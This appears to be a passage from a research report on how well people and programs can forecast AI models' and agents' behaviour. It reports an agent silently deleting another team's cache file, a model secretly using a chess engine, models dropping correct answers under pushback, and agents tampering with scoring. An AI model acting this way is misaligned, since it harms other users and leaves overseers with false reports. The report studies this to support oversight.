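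An accurate forecaster has less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised forecasters' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, removing about 35% of their errors (0.0955/0.275).

These cases suit explanations unusually well because a patient's profile is a short list of features, and an explanation can name the one that decided the answer. Explanations also made the forecasters less likely to predict a change when the answer had stayed the same. The five did this in 17% to 39% of such cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. People may not overpredict changes in this way, in which case they would gain less from explanations. The two most accurate forecasters gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

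All five forecasters got the next answer wrong for about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although an explanation can count even if the forecasters would also have been wrong without it. In one clearly misleading case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, killing four men and sparing four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women switched places.

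People may also be worse than models at getting useful information from an explanation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people which parts of a model's written reasoning depended on which others. Participants were right 29% of the time, just above chance, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

### Forecasting a chatbot from its instructions

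Sometimes the forecaster has written some of the model's instructions. Many services let users create a chatbot by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and then to forecast eight of its traits on scales such as unempathetic to empathetic.

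The researchers compared these forecasts with scores computed from the internal activity of the model, a small version of Llama 3.2. For each trait, they instructed the model to show the trait in some responses and its opposite in others, then took the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases. This difference defines a direction, and the score measures how far a new system prompt moves the model's internal activity in that direction.

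People were fairly good at telling which prompts would score higher. For empathy, the correlation between forecasts and scores was 0.683, so the forecasts accounted for a little under half of the variation in scores. Forecasts correlated positively with scores for all 15 traits the researchers could analyse, counting the two ends of each scale as separate traits.

People often misjudged the levels, with significant errors on 11 of the 15 traits. They were mostly too optimistic, expecting their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user). They also expected them to be funnier and much less serious. The 11 errors overlap, because overestimating honesty and underestimating sycophancy are the same mistake on one scale.

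The evidence for optimism is weaker than the evidence that people could rank prompts. A score of 1 meant that the trait was as extreme as it was with the strongest prompts the researchers had generated for it, while participants chose a number from 0 to 10 with no such reference point. Someone who gave their chatbot 8 for empathy may have meant only that it would be kind. This mismatch can make participants' ratings look too high or too low without affecting how well they correlate with the scores.

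The scores also only estimate what the chatbots did. When the researchers checked them against the trait level requested in artificial prompts, the scores worked well for empathy but poorly for hallucination (making things up). A participant whose forecast disagreed with the score might still have been right about the conversation.

Half the participants then saw their chatbot's scores in a circular chart. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. At the end, they trusted their chatbots somewhat more than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13), but they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Karny and colleagues collected trait forecasts only before showing the chart, so they couldn't test whether it made forecasts more accurate. They could have done so by asking for the forecasts again afterwards and comparing both sets with the actual conversations.

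### Asking the model about itself

A forecaster could instead ask the model what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine sets of behavioural tests with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each exam subject. Each model predicted its own rates, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A high score means that the model tended to predict higher rates for the subjects in which it abandoned correct answers more often.

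| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, given its results in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | +0.35 |
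| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The correlations were +0.24 and +0.28, a difference small enough to be chance. Other models' statements about themselves did better, at +0.35, but that figure comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which took one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model that gave them.

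On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something is therefore poor evidence that it won't. Larger, newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

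Other models' behaviour predicts a target model's behaviour well only where models behave alike. The two correlated at +0.89 on tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but at −0.09 on one set of tests of whether agents break the policies they are given. Forecasting an agent's actions may therefore require evidence about that particular agent.

These results seem to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations helped forecasters more than other models' explanations of the same answer. But that advantage was small even for the GPT-5 family, where it was largest. A model's own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and other models' removed 31.7%, a difference of roughly one forecast in a hundred. The tasks also differ. Explaining an answer just given may draw on whatever produced it, while predicting a rate across many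 situations requires a summary of behaviour that the model may never have formed. Training can help somewhat. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model trained to explain itself described its current behaviour better than an outside model did. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed its behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it behaved before training.

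Models are also too optimistic about whether they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

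Models also report more confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for a model's confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should total 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the options appeared as the user's answers, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

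### What to show the forecasters

Forecasters in an experiment should see the same evidence that people will have when they make the real decision. If a product's users see past answers but no explanations, so should the forecasters. For an untested model, results from similar models are probably a better starting point than the model's description of itself. If the model has a record, forecasters should see it. Given the same past results, an outside model predicted the target model's behaviour better than the target did (+0.28 against +0.19).

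Some forecasters should make the same forecasts without help, whatever kind of help the others get. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave consistently with its explanations. After one version of the training, forecasters who saw no explanation were right 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. If accuracy with an explanation had been 82% both before and after, the gain from explanations would have fallen from 9 points to 3.5. That would look like a failure, even though the model had become easier to predict. To compare how predictable two models are, an experimenter needs to know the accuracy without help as well as the gain from it.

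"Without help" also needs a definition, because seeing the model's first answer is a form of help. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested gave almost the same answer to every case, so seeing one answer made the others much easier to predict, and its explanation added little. A study could randomly assign people to see only the new question, the question and the model's first answer, or both of these and the explanation. Random assignment avoids the problem of everyone seeing the explanations last.

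Using a language model as the forecaster is much cheaper than recruiting people, and some evidence supports it. When Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied about a StrategyQA question, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other (0.49 versus 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the target to stand in for human forecasters.

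But when Hong and Roth gave people and language models the same forecasting task, the models often disagreed with the people. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same yes/no forecast as people about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. The stronger GPT-4.1 did so only about 57% of the time, averaged across the seven question types. Random guessing would match people's forecasts 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from people disagreeing with each other, so a study that uses a model as a judge should also measure how often two people agree.

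The researchers would also have reached a different conclusion about explanations if they had relied on the judges. With explanations, average accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for people. Much of that difference comes from the scoring, because the judges could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as an error, while people always had to choose. On one set of questions, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, but they also reduced the share of questions it declined from 23.2% to 8.1%. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined, its accuracy would have risen from 77.6% to about 85%, which is about half the original gain. Even with identical scoring, an experimenter would need forecasts from people on a sample of the questions to know whether people benefited as much as the judge did.

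## Forecasting the decisions and actions of agents

To forecast an agent's behaviour, a forecaster must predict a series of actions instead of a single answer, and each action affects what the agent can do next. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programming teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

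A forecaster could predict the agent's next command in that run, its whole series of commands, or whether it would free up the space. Someone who correctly predicted whether it would free up the space could still have missed the deletion.

### Next step, route or outcome

To forecast the next step, a person looks at everything the agent has done so far and predicts one action. They then see what the agent did before forecasting again, so one mistake doesn't carry over into the next forecast. This method suits someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time, but it gives them very little warning.

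Forecasting an agent's whole sequence of actions means predicting many steps without seeing any of them. If a forecaster gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will get ten steps in a row right about 35% of the time, and 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. In practice, one error can also lead to others. A forecaster who is wrong about which file the agent will open will go on to predict what it does with the wrong file.

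Requiring a forecast to match an agent's exact sequence of steps is a harsh standard, because it often doesn't matter which of two files an agent reads first. An experimenter can instead score the share of steps that people forecast correctly. But this weights every step equally, so someone who predicts 49 harmless commands and misses one disastrous deletion scores 98%.

The outcome of an agent's task can be easier to predict than the steps it takes, just as a passenger can expect to reach the airport without knowing the driver's route. But this depends on how well the agent recovers from its mistakes. Suppose a job has 20 necessary steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If it never recovers from a mistake, it finishes the job 67% of the time. If it catches and fixes half its mistakes, it finishes 82% of the time. Someone who has only watched it do single steps may expect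 it to finish more often than it does in either case.

### Half of a lunar landing

The spacecraft experiment gives the clearest measurement of how well people forecast an agent trained with RL. Kandul and colleagues recruited 119 students in Zurich, who first played 30 rounds of the landing game. The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by the neural network and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the flight, and the students forecast, without feedback, whether the craft would land successfully. The researchers picked one of each student's forecasts about each pilot at random and paid 8 Swiss francs for each of the two that was correct.

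The researchers matched the two pilots' success rates, so neither was easier to forecast just because it succeeded more often. Only some students knew which pilot was flying. The pilots succeeded 60% of the time, so always forecasting success would have been right 60% of the time. The last column of the table uses that rate to combine the results for successes and failures.

| Condition | Pilot | Correct on successes | Correct on failures | Correct overall |
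|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told who was flying | AI | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Told who was flying | Human | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Not told | AI | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Not told | Human | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

The students beat the 60% baseline for the human pilot but not for the AI. The baseline is slightly unfair to them because nobody had told them how often the pilots succeeded. They still learned something from watching the AI. When they knew which pilot was flying, they forecast success for 62% of the AI's successful landings and 46% of its failed ones, a difference of 16 points. For the human pilot, the figures were 70% and 34%, a difference of 36 points.

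The students forecast success about 55% of the time for each pilot, so they weren't more pessimistic about the AI, but they had more trouble telling which of its landings would succeed. This gap was nearly as large among students who didn't know who was flying, so attitudes to AI don't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's unusual strategy of sliding in from outside the flags.

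That strategy could have made the forecasts worse in two ways. People may have misread what they saw, or the first part of the flight may have contained less information about how it would end. If the AI's success depends on a late slide, even an excellent forecaster might struggle halfway through, while a human pilot's craft may already be steady over the centre. Misreading would add to the excess loss and missing information would raise the noise floor, but the experiment can't separate the two. Training a program to forecast from the same clips would help separate them. If it did equally well for both pilots, people must have missed useful information about the AI.

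The students also estimated how many of their 20 forecasts about each pilot were right, with a small reward for an estimate within one of the true number. On average, they believed they had done equally well for both, although they had predicted the human better. Kandul and colleagues worry that a supervisor who doesn't notice such a gap won't try to close it. But in this game the students weren't overconfident about the AI, since they judged their forecasts of it quite accurately and underrated their forecasts of the human.

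Students who were better at the game were no better at forecasting, though they thought they were. The students landed successfully in only 10.5% of their own rounds, and most never did. Each extra 10 points in landing success went with about 2 extra points in the forecasting accuracy they claimed. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that its best programmer is also the best person to forecast a coding agent.

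The experiment had no agent trained by imitation. A second network, trained to copy the human pilot's key presses, would have shown whether people struggle to predict AI pilots in general or only the strategy that RL found. The result shows that people forecast one RL-trained network less well than a human operator, but not that RL was the cause. The three-arm comparison proposed later in this report would test whether it was.

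### Five moves ahead

The landing experiment tested forecasts of outcomes, whereas *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 people to forecast individual actions in a simple game. A player moves around a grid of walls and coloured blocks, and on each turn can stay still, move in one of four directions, or pick up or drop a block. Forecasters watched 20 moves and then predicted the next five. With six options per turn, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible five-move sequences.

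In one study, the players were ten short programs the researchers had written, with rules such as "walk around the edge clockwise" or "carry a green block to a corner". In another, people acted out the same ten rules. None of the players was a trained model, so these studies can't show how RL compares with imitation either.

The researchers also built a forecasting program, called ROTE. It asks a language model to write about 30 small computer programs that might explain the moves so far. It then gives each candidate a weight:

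weight of candidate ∝ prior × product, over all observed moves, of P(move | candidate)

A candidate's prior is the probability that the language model would write it. P(move | candidate) is 1 − ε if the candidate predicted the move and ε/5 if it didn't, where ε is a small allowance for error split equally among the five other moves. If ε is 0.1, each wrong prediction makes a candidate 0.9/0.02 = 45 times less likely than a correct one would. If two candidates have equal priors, one that matches all 20 moves therefore gets about 2,000 times the weight of one that matches 18. The forecast is the move whose candidates have the most total weight.

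The table shows the best accuracy achieved by ROTE, by asking a language model directly, and by AutoToM, a program that infers a player's beliefs and goals and uses them to predict the player's actions.

| Players being forecast | Target | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted players | About ten moves | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People acting out the scripts | About ten moves | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
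| Language-model agents doing housework in a simulator | One action | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE was not significantly worse than people at predicting the scripted players, either on the next move (p = 0.31) or over several moves (p = 0.17). Jha and colleagues also report that it matched people's accuracy at forecasting a human player's next move, and they describe its performance as human-level. That description is generous, because a study with 25 forecasters could easily miss a moderate difference. People had also already watched three other runs by the same player, while ROTE saw only the current one, and people forecast five moves while ROTE forecast ten.

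When forecasting human players, ROTE did better than people on repetitive rules, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did much better when the player was trying to move all the pink blocks to a corner, perhaps because they recognised the goal and could work out the moves from it. Language-model agents usually have a goal and rarely repeat a fixed pattern, so people might well beat ROTE at forecasting them. The paper tested only programs on that task.

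The household-agent task was also fairly narrow. ROTE predicted which of 19 kinds of action came next, such as picking something up, but not which object the agent would pick up. Predicting whether a robot is about to throw away the right box requires predicting the object too.

### Predicting one decision from others

An agent's decision may be easier to forecast if it fits with the agent's other decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this with nine models and three kinds of case. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether players in the deception game Werewolf were secretly werewolves, and which version of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each kind had 500 cases, with 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such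 as whether to screen the patient.

A statistical program, which the paper calls an observer, tried to summarise all of a model's answers about a case with one number, z, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as how strongly the model believes that, for example, the patient has the disease. When a question states a threshold τ for acting, the observer can forecast the decision with

logit P(model acts) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

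where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The number α allows for a general tendency to act or not to act. β measures how sharply the decision changes around the threshold.

Suppose z is 0.12 for a patient and α is 0. If β is 5, the forecast chance of screening is 74% when the instruction is to screen at a probability of 10% or more, and 5% when the threshold is 20%. If β is only 1, the forecasts are 55% and 35%. The decisions of the model with β = 1 are much harder to predict, even though z is the same, because they depend only weakly on z.

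The observer saw a model's answers to one group of questions and forecast its answers to the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Its squared error was 60 to 90% lower than if it had always forecast the average answer to each question, so knowing the base rates doesn't fully explain its success. Its forecasts were much worse for weaker models. It could also forecast the most capable models' decisions in a kind of case it hadn't trained on, or when the question presented the same choice as a bet instead of a threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would accept the bet.

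Part of this pattern probably comes from the model following instructions. Of the 13 decisions about each case, 12 came with a stated threshold, the costs of errors or the terms of a bet, which together with z largely determine what the model should do. A model that follows such rules will be easier to forecast than one that ignores them. Real agents often have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the result is less informative about those decisions.

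A model's decision about a case can also depend on how it happened to reason on that run. For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder generated several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A forecaster who reads the reasoning from the current run can therefore have a lower noise floor than one who sees only the case.

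### From programs to people

People did not forecast a language-model agent in either study. ROTE and the observer succeeded, which shows that an agent's past behaviour contains useful information about what it will do next, but a person may not be able to extract it. The observer learned from about 320 cases of each kind, with all 16 of a model's answers to each, and then combined the evidence by exact calculation. A customer might see a dozen answers and remember only the most unusual ones. People also tend to assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for an AI.

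People may be able to forecast an agent even when a program fails to, as they did with the pink blocks. A program's score is best used as a benchmark for what a forecaster could achieve with the same evidence. If people do much worse than the program, better training or a forecasting tool might help them. If both do badly, the agent may be erratic, or both may be missing the same pattern.

One of Smolin and Wilder's results suggests a forecasting rule simple enough for people to use. For the best models, a single stated probability preserved over 90% of the observer's ability to rank cases better than chance. A person could ask the model how likely the disease is and forecast its decision by comparing the answer with the threshold in the instructions. This is more promising than asking a model what it would do, which worked badly in the earlier self-prediction tests, because the question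 is about the patient rather than the model. An experiment could easily test whether people forecast better when given the stated probability.

The rule might not work for longer tasks. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and suggest testing other tasks next. An agent working for an hour keeps learning new things, so the probability it gave at the start may soon be out of date.

### Rare events

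The actions that people most want to forecast are often rare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries they should respect, as in the deleted cache file. The reported average rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Faisal, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

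Someone who always forecasts "will not cheat" is therefore right 99.2% of the time for Astra and 37.2% for Flash, without knowing anything about either model. By comparison, a forecaster with real insight might predict cheating in 80% of the runs where it happens and 5% of the runs where it doesn't.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating, per 1,000 | 8 | 628 |
| Accuracy of always forecasting "will not cheat" | 99.2% | 37.2% |
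| Accuracy of the forecaster with insight | 94.9% | 85.6% |
| Share of that forecaster's warnings that are right | 11% | 96% |

For Astra, the forecaster with insight has the lower accuracy, even though they catch most of the cheating and the other forecaster catches none. Nearly nine in ten of their warnings are false alarms. Those warnings might still be useful if checking a run takes little effort and missing a case does serious harm. The Brier score can't reward the forecaster with insight much either, because always forecasting 0.8% for Astra already scores about 0.008, and a perfect score is 0.

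The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean a small risk in each one, or a 20% risk in one and none in the other 24. A forecaster can do no better than repeat the base rate in the first case, but in the second they only need to recognise the risky scenario.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the situation can affect a model's behaviour. An earlier version of GPT-6 Astra played chess in a test that was supposed to measure "your ability". It used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of ability as relying on one's own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five runs. Even if this version cheated in only 0.8% of runs on average elsewhere, a forecaster who used that figure to predict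 its behaviour in the first set-up would have been badly wrong.

Hoang argues that the original instructions could reasonably be read as allowing the chess engine, in which case using it wasn't cheating. Two people might both foresee the agent's action and still disagree about whether to forecast "cheating". It is better to ask them whether the agent will use the engine, which has a clear answer, and decide separately whether to call that cheating.

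Base rates also don't transfer reliably between tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Gray Swan's rates as 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety. Both tests suggest that Grok cheats far more than Claude, but someone who used Gray Swan's rate to forecast Opus 5.5's rate on CheatBench would have predicted less than half the actual figure.

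An event that is rare in one run can become likely over many. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate adds up. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will almost certainly not cheat in the next run, but there is a 55% chance that it will cheat at least once in 100 runs.

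Mistakes in recording what happened matter more when the event is rare. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A forecaster who correctly predicted one of the missed cases would get a bad score for it. False alarms can be just as harmful. If a monitor wrongly flagged only 0.5% of Astra's honest runs, it would add about five false cases to the eight real ones in every 1,000 runs. An experimenter should therefore have people check all the flagged runs and a sample of the others.

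A study of rare events also needs enough of them. If 0.8% of runs involve cheating, an experimenter would need about 6,250 runs to collect 50 with cheating. The experimenter could then show forecasters those 50 and 50 honest runs, stopping just before any cheating began. AUC would still measure how well the forecasters ranked the runs, because it doesn't depend on how common cheating is. But the forecasters' probabilities would need adjusting. If someone who knows that half the runs involve cheating gives one of them an 80% chance, the same evidence would justify only about 3% at the usual rate of 0.8%.

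## Whether imitation training makes a model easier to predict

Someone who has read hundreds of crime novels can make good guesses about the next one. For example, someone will probably be murdered in the early chapters, and the detective will probably solve the case. If a language model has learned to write crime novels just like these, the same guesses should work for its novels.

This is the strongest reason to think that imitation training makes a model easier to predict. Johnston's essay on text-generating "mimics" develops the idea into a mathematical argument and explains when people's forecasts should remain accurate after RL and when they should fail.

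### Forecasting the text, and so the model

A mimic gives a probability P(x) to each text x that might come next, and picks one according to those probabilities. A forecaster has probabilities F(x) for what a human author would write next. If F is close to P, the forecaster can also use F to predict the mimic, without knowing how it works. The essay calls this match synchronisation.

F and P should grow closer because both come from the same human text. The essay relies on a theorem about two reasoners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If both see the same endless sequence, and neither initially rules out anything the other considers possible, their forecasts eventually agree.

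Nobody can assign a probability to every possible book, so the essay extends the argument to broad features such as genre and quality. A reader who has enjoyed 30% of the fantasy novels they have read can expect to enjoy about 30% of the mimic's, even if they couldn't write one themselves. The argument is simplest when the order of the books carries no information, because readers then need only past frequencies to forecast these features.

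Real forecasters fall well short of these conditions. Reading the trillions of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data would take one person more than 30,000 years without a break. People know broadly what other people write without reading all of it, but they know much less about obscure forums, computer logs and text from other models.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long agreement takes, and some features may take much longer than others. According to the essay, a forecaster could become good at predicting whether a mimic will do its immediate job but still find it hard to predict whether the mimic is safe.

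A forecaster must also work out whom the model is imitating. A base model continuing a question about chest pain might write like a doctor or like someone selling vitamins, because human text includes writing by both.

Synchronisation also gives the forecaster only the right probabilities. If the doctor and the vitamin seller are equally likely, a perfect forecaster still assigns each a 50% chance and gets an average Brier score of 0.25. Human writing is so varied that imitation training can reduce the excess loss and still leave a high noise floor.

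The essay proposes testing the basic idea by training one classifier on human text and another on a mimic's text, then comparing how well each labels new text from the mimic. If the argument is right, the first classifier should catch up with the second as mimics improve.

### Reward with a penalty

RL doesn't have to undo synchronisation, because developers can penalise a model for moving away from its base model. Training then maximises

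𝔼_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ gives the base model's probabilities and π the trained model's, r(x) is the reward for output x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^{r(x)/β} / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to give r(x) in terms of π*(x), and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximum is there.

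In this formula, two outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The essay uses the extreme case where the reward is 0 for outputs with some desired property and minus infinity for all others. The trained model then produces only outputs with that property, in the same proportions as the base model.

Suppose 60% of a base model's novels are fantasy and 40% are crime, and that half of the fantasy novels and a quarter of the crime novels end happily. Happy fantasy then makes up 30% of the novels and happy crime 10%, so three-quarters of the happy novels are fantasy. If a developer uses this method to train the model to write only happy endings, three-quarters of its novels will be fantasy. A reader who knows human novels could predict that without reading any of the model's novels. With a reward of 1 for a happy ending and β = 0.5, 83% of the novels would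 end happily, and three-quarters of those would still be fantasy.

The essay describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write programs that compile, meaning that a computer accepts them as valid code. Without the penalty, many more of its programs compiled, but they became shorter and simpler. Fewer compiled when the researchers added the penalty, but those programs stayed closer to the compiling programs GPT-2 wrote before this training.

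Even with a penalty that works perfectly, a model can surprise forecasters if the desired property is rare. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the base model solves it honestly once in 10 million attempts, but passes the tests by cheating once in 10,000. Of the attempts that pass, 99.9% are cheats, and training the model to pass would preserve that share. A forecaster thinking of the programs people normally write would expect an honest solution.

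Johnston was unsure of the argument too, giving a 45% chance that fine-tuning can roughly preserve a forecaster's expectations in the ways that matter.

### The persuasive book

The argument fails when the reward depends on something the model's output only partly controls. In the essay's main example, a developer rewards a model for writing books that persuade people. A randomly chosen person reads each book, and the reward is 0 if they agree with its thesis and minus infinity if they don't.

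Every book the trained model writes argues that the sky is blue. A forecaster might have expected persuasive books on many topics, because the 1% of the base model's books that persuade a reader cover a wide range.

This happens because an infinite penalty rules out any book that has some chance of failing. A book on tax reform that persuades 90% of readers is ruled out because it fails with the other 10%. Training therefore selected only books that are certain to persuade, although the forecaster had asked which books are typical when persuasion succeeds.

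The same thing can happen with ordinary rewards. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's books argues that the sky is blue and persuades every reader, while each of the others persuades 1% of its readers. Books about the sky then account for only about 1% of the readers persuaded. If persuading a reader earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 1 for a book about the sky and 0.01 for any other. The formula above then gives the following shares.

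| Penalty strength β | Share of the trained model's books that argue the sky is blue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% |

Between the first row and the last, the model goes from almost never writing about the sky to writing about little else. A forecaster who knows everything about human books but not the value of β could be badly wrong about how often the model writes about the sky.

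Rewards from the outside world cause this problem because a text rarely determines how people or markets will respond to it. Whether a program compiles, by contrast, depends only on the program. To predict the result of training on an uncertain reward, a forecaster must know which outputs succeed most reliably, and people may rarely produce those outputs. The spacecraft network's slide along the ground was such a strategy, although that network had no human pilot's behaviour to stay close to.

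### Predicting people without thinking like them

The synchronisation argument covers what a mimic writes but not how it works. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write is a different and harder task than writing it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The page's author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model predicting the page must factor 8,633 to predict the numbers that follow. With much larger primes, multiplying is still easy, but factoring becomes extremely hard.

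Yudkowsky also compares a good predictor to an actress who plays someone prone to mistakes. She has to work out which mistakes her character would make, but she need not be as prone to them herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on this task ended up thinking the way humans do.

A model's unfamiliar way of thinking matters to a forecaster only where the imitation fails. For example, a model that has learned the format of the list but can't factor large numbers may write two plausible but wrong numbers. The list's author would hardly ever make that mistake, so someone who knew only the human list wouldn't expect it from the model.

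One reader replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, and that the resulting model could still be an imitator. The reader also pointed out that the question was becoming less relevant because developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend a version of the imitation argument for the most extreme behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did would be a very poor imitation of one. They also respond to Yudkowsky's older argument that a good predictor might contain a goal-directed process for choosing what to pay attention to, and that this process might seek power in order to predict better. They reply that the process's choices would never have visibly affected anything outside the computation it belongs to, so the simplest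 thing for it to learn would be that its choices can't do so, and it would have no reason to seek power.

Their argument is more useful for ruling out catastrophes than for everyday forecasts. Even if a forecaster is sure that a model won't do anything no human has ever done, they still have to predict which of the many things humans do it will do.

### More regular answers after RL

RL may also make a model easier to predict by making its answers more alike. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, and adjusted the sampling settings so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall.

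The RLHF models repeated much more text across their answers to the same prompt than the base models did. On average, the most common run of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in 60% of their answers, and the most common run of 25, about a sentence, appeared in a quarter. Long phrases often recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. The base models' answers had no such shared outline.

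When continuing their own text, the RLHF models also gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs this predictability to write a long, coherent answer, because it has to predict what it will write later.

RLHF had made the same models less like human authors and given them more distinct behaviour of their own. They had become worse at predicting human text, even in collections of the kind of dialogue that RLHF targeted, and further training on those collections didn't close the gap.

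Whether that helps a forecaster depends on what they have read. After reading five of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt, a forecaster can probably predict much of the sixth. But a forecaster who has read only human text can't know which phrases the model will repeat. The noise floor may have fallen while excess loss rose for forecasters new to the model.

Repeated wording may not make the substance of an answer easier to predict. Two answers about a headache can share an opening, an outline and a closing warning but recommend different medicines. The RLHF models had also learned from supervised examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. All of the models are older than today's reasoning models.

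### Less like people

In a much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes models' choices less like people's. They gathered transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. The researchers gave the transcripts to language models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the key the participant had pressed.

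They used the log score to compare each base model with its post-trained versions, and reported the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow users' requests, 0.14 for reasoning models, and 0.07 for models that had learned to process images.

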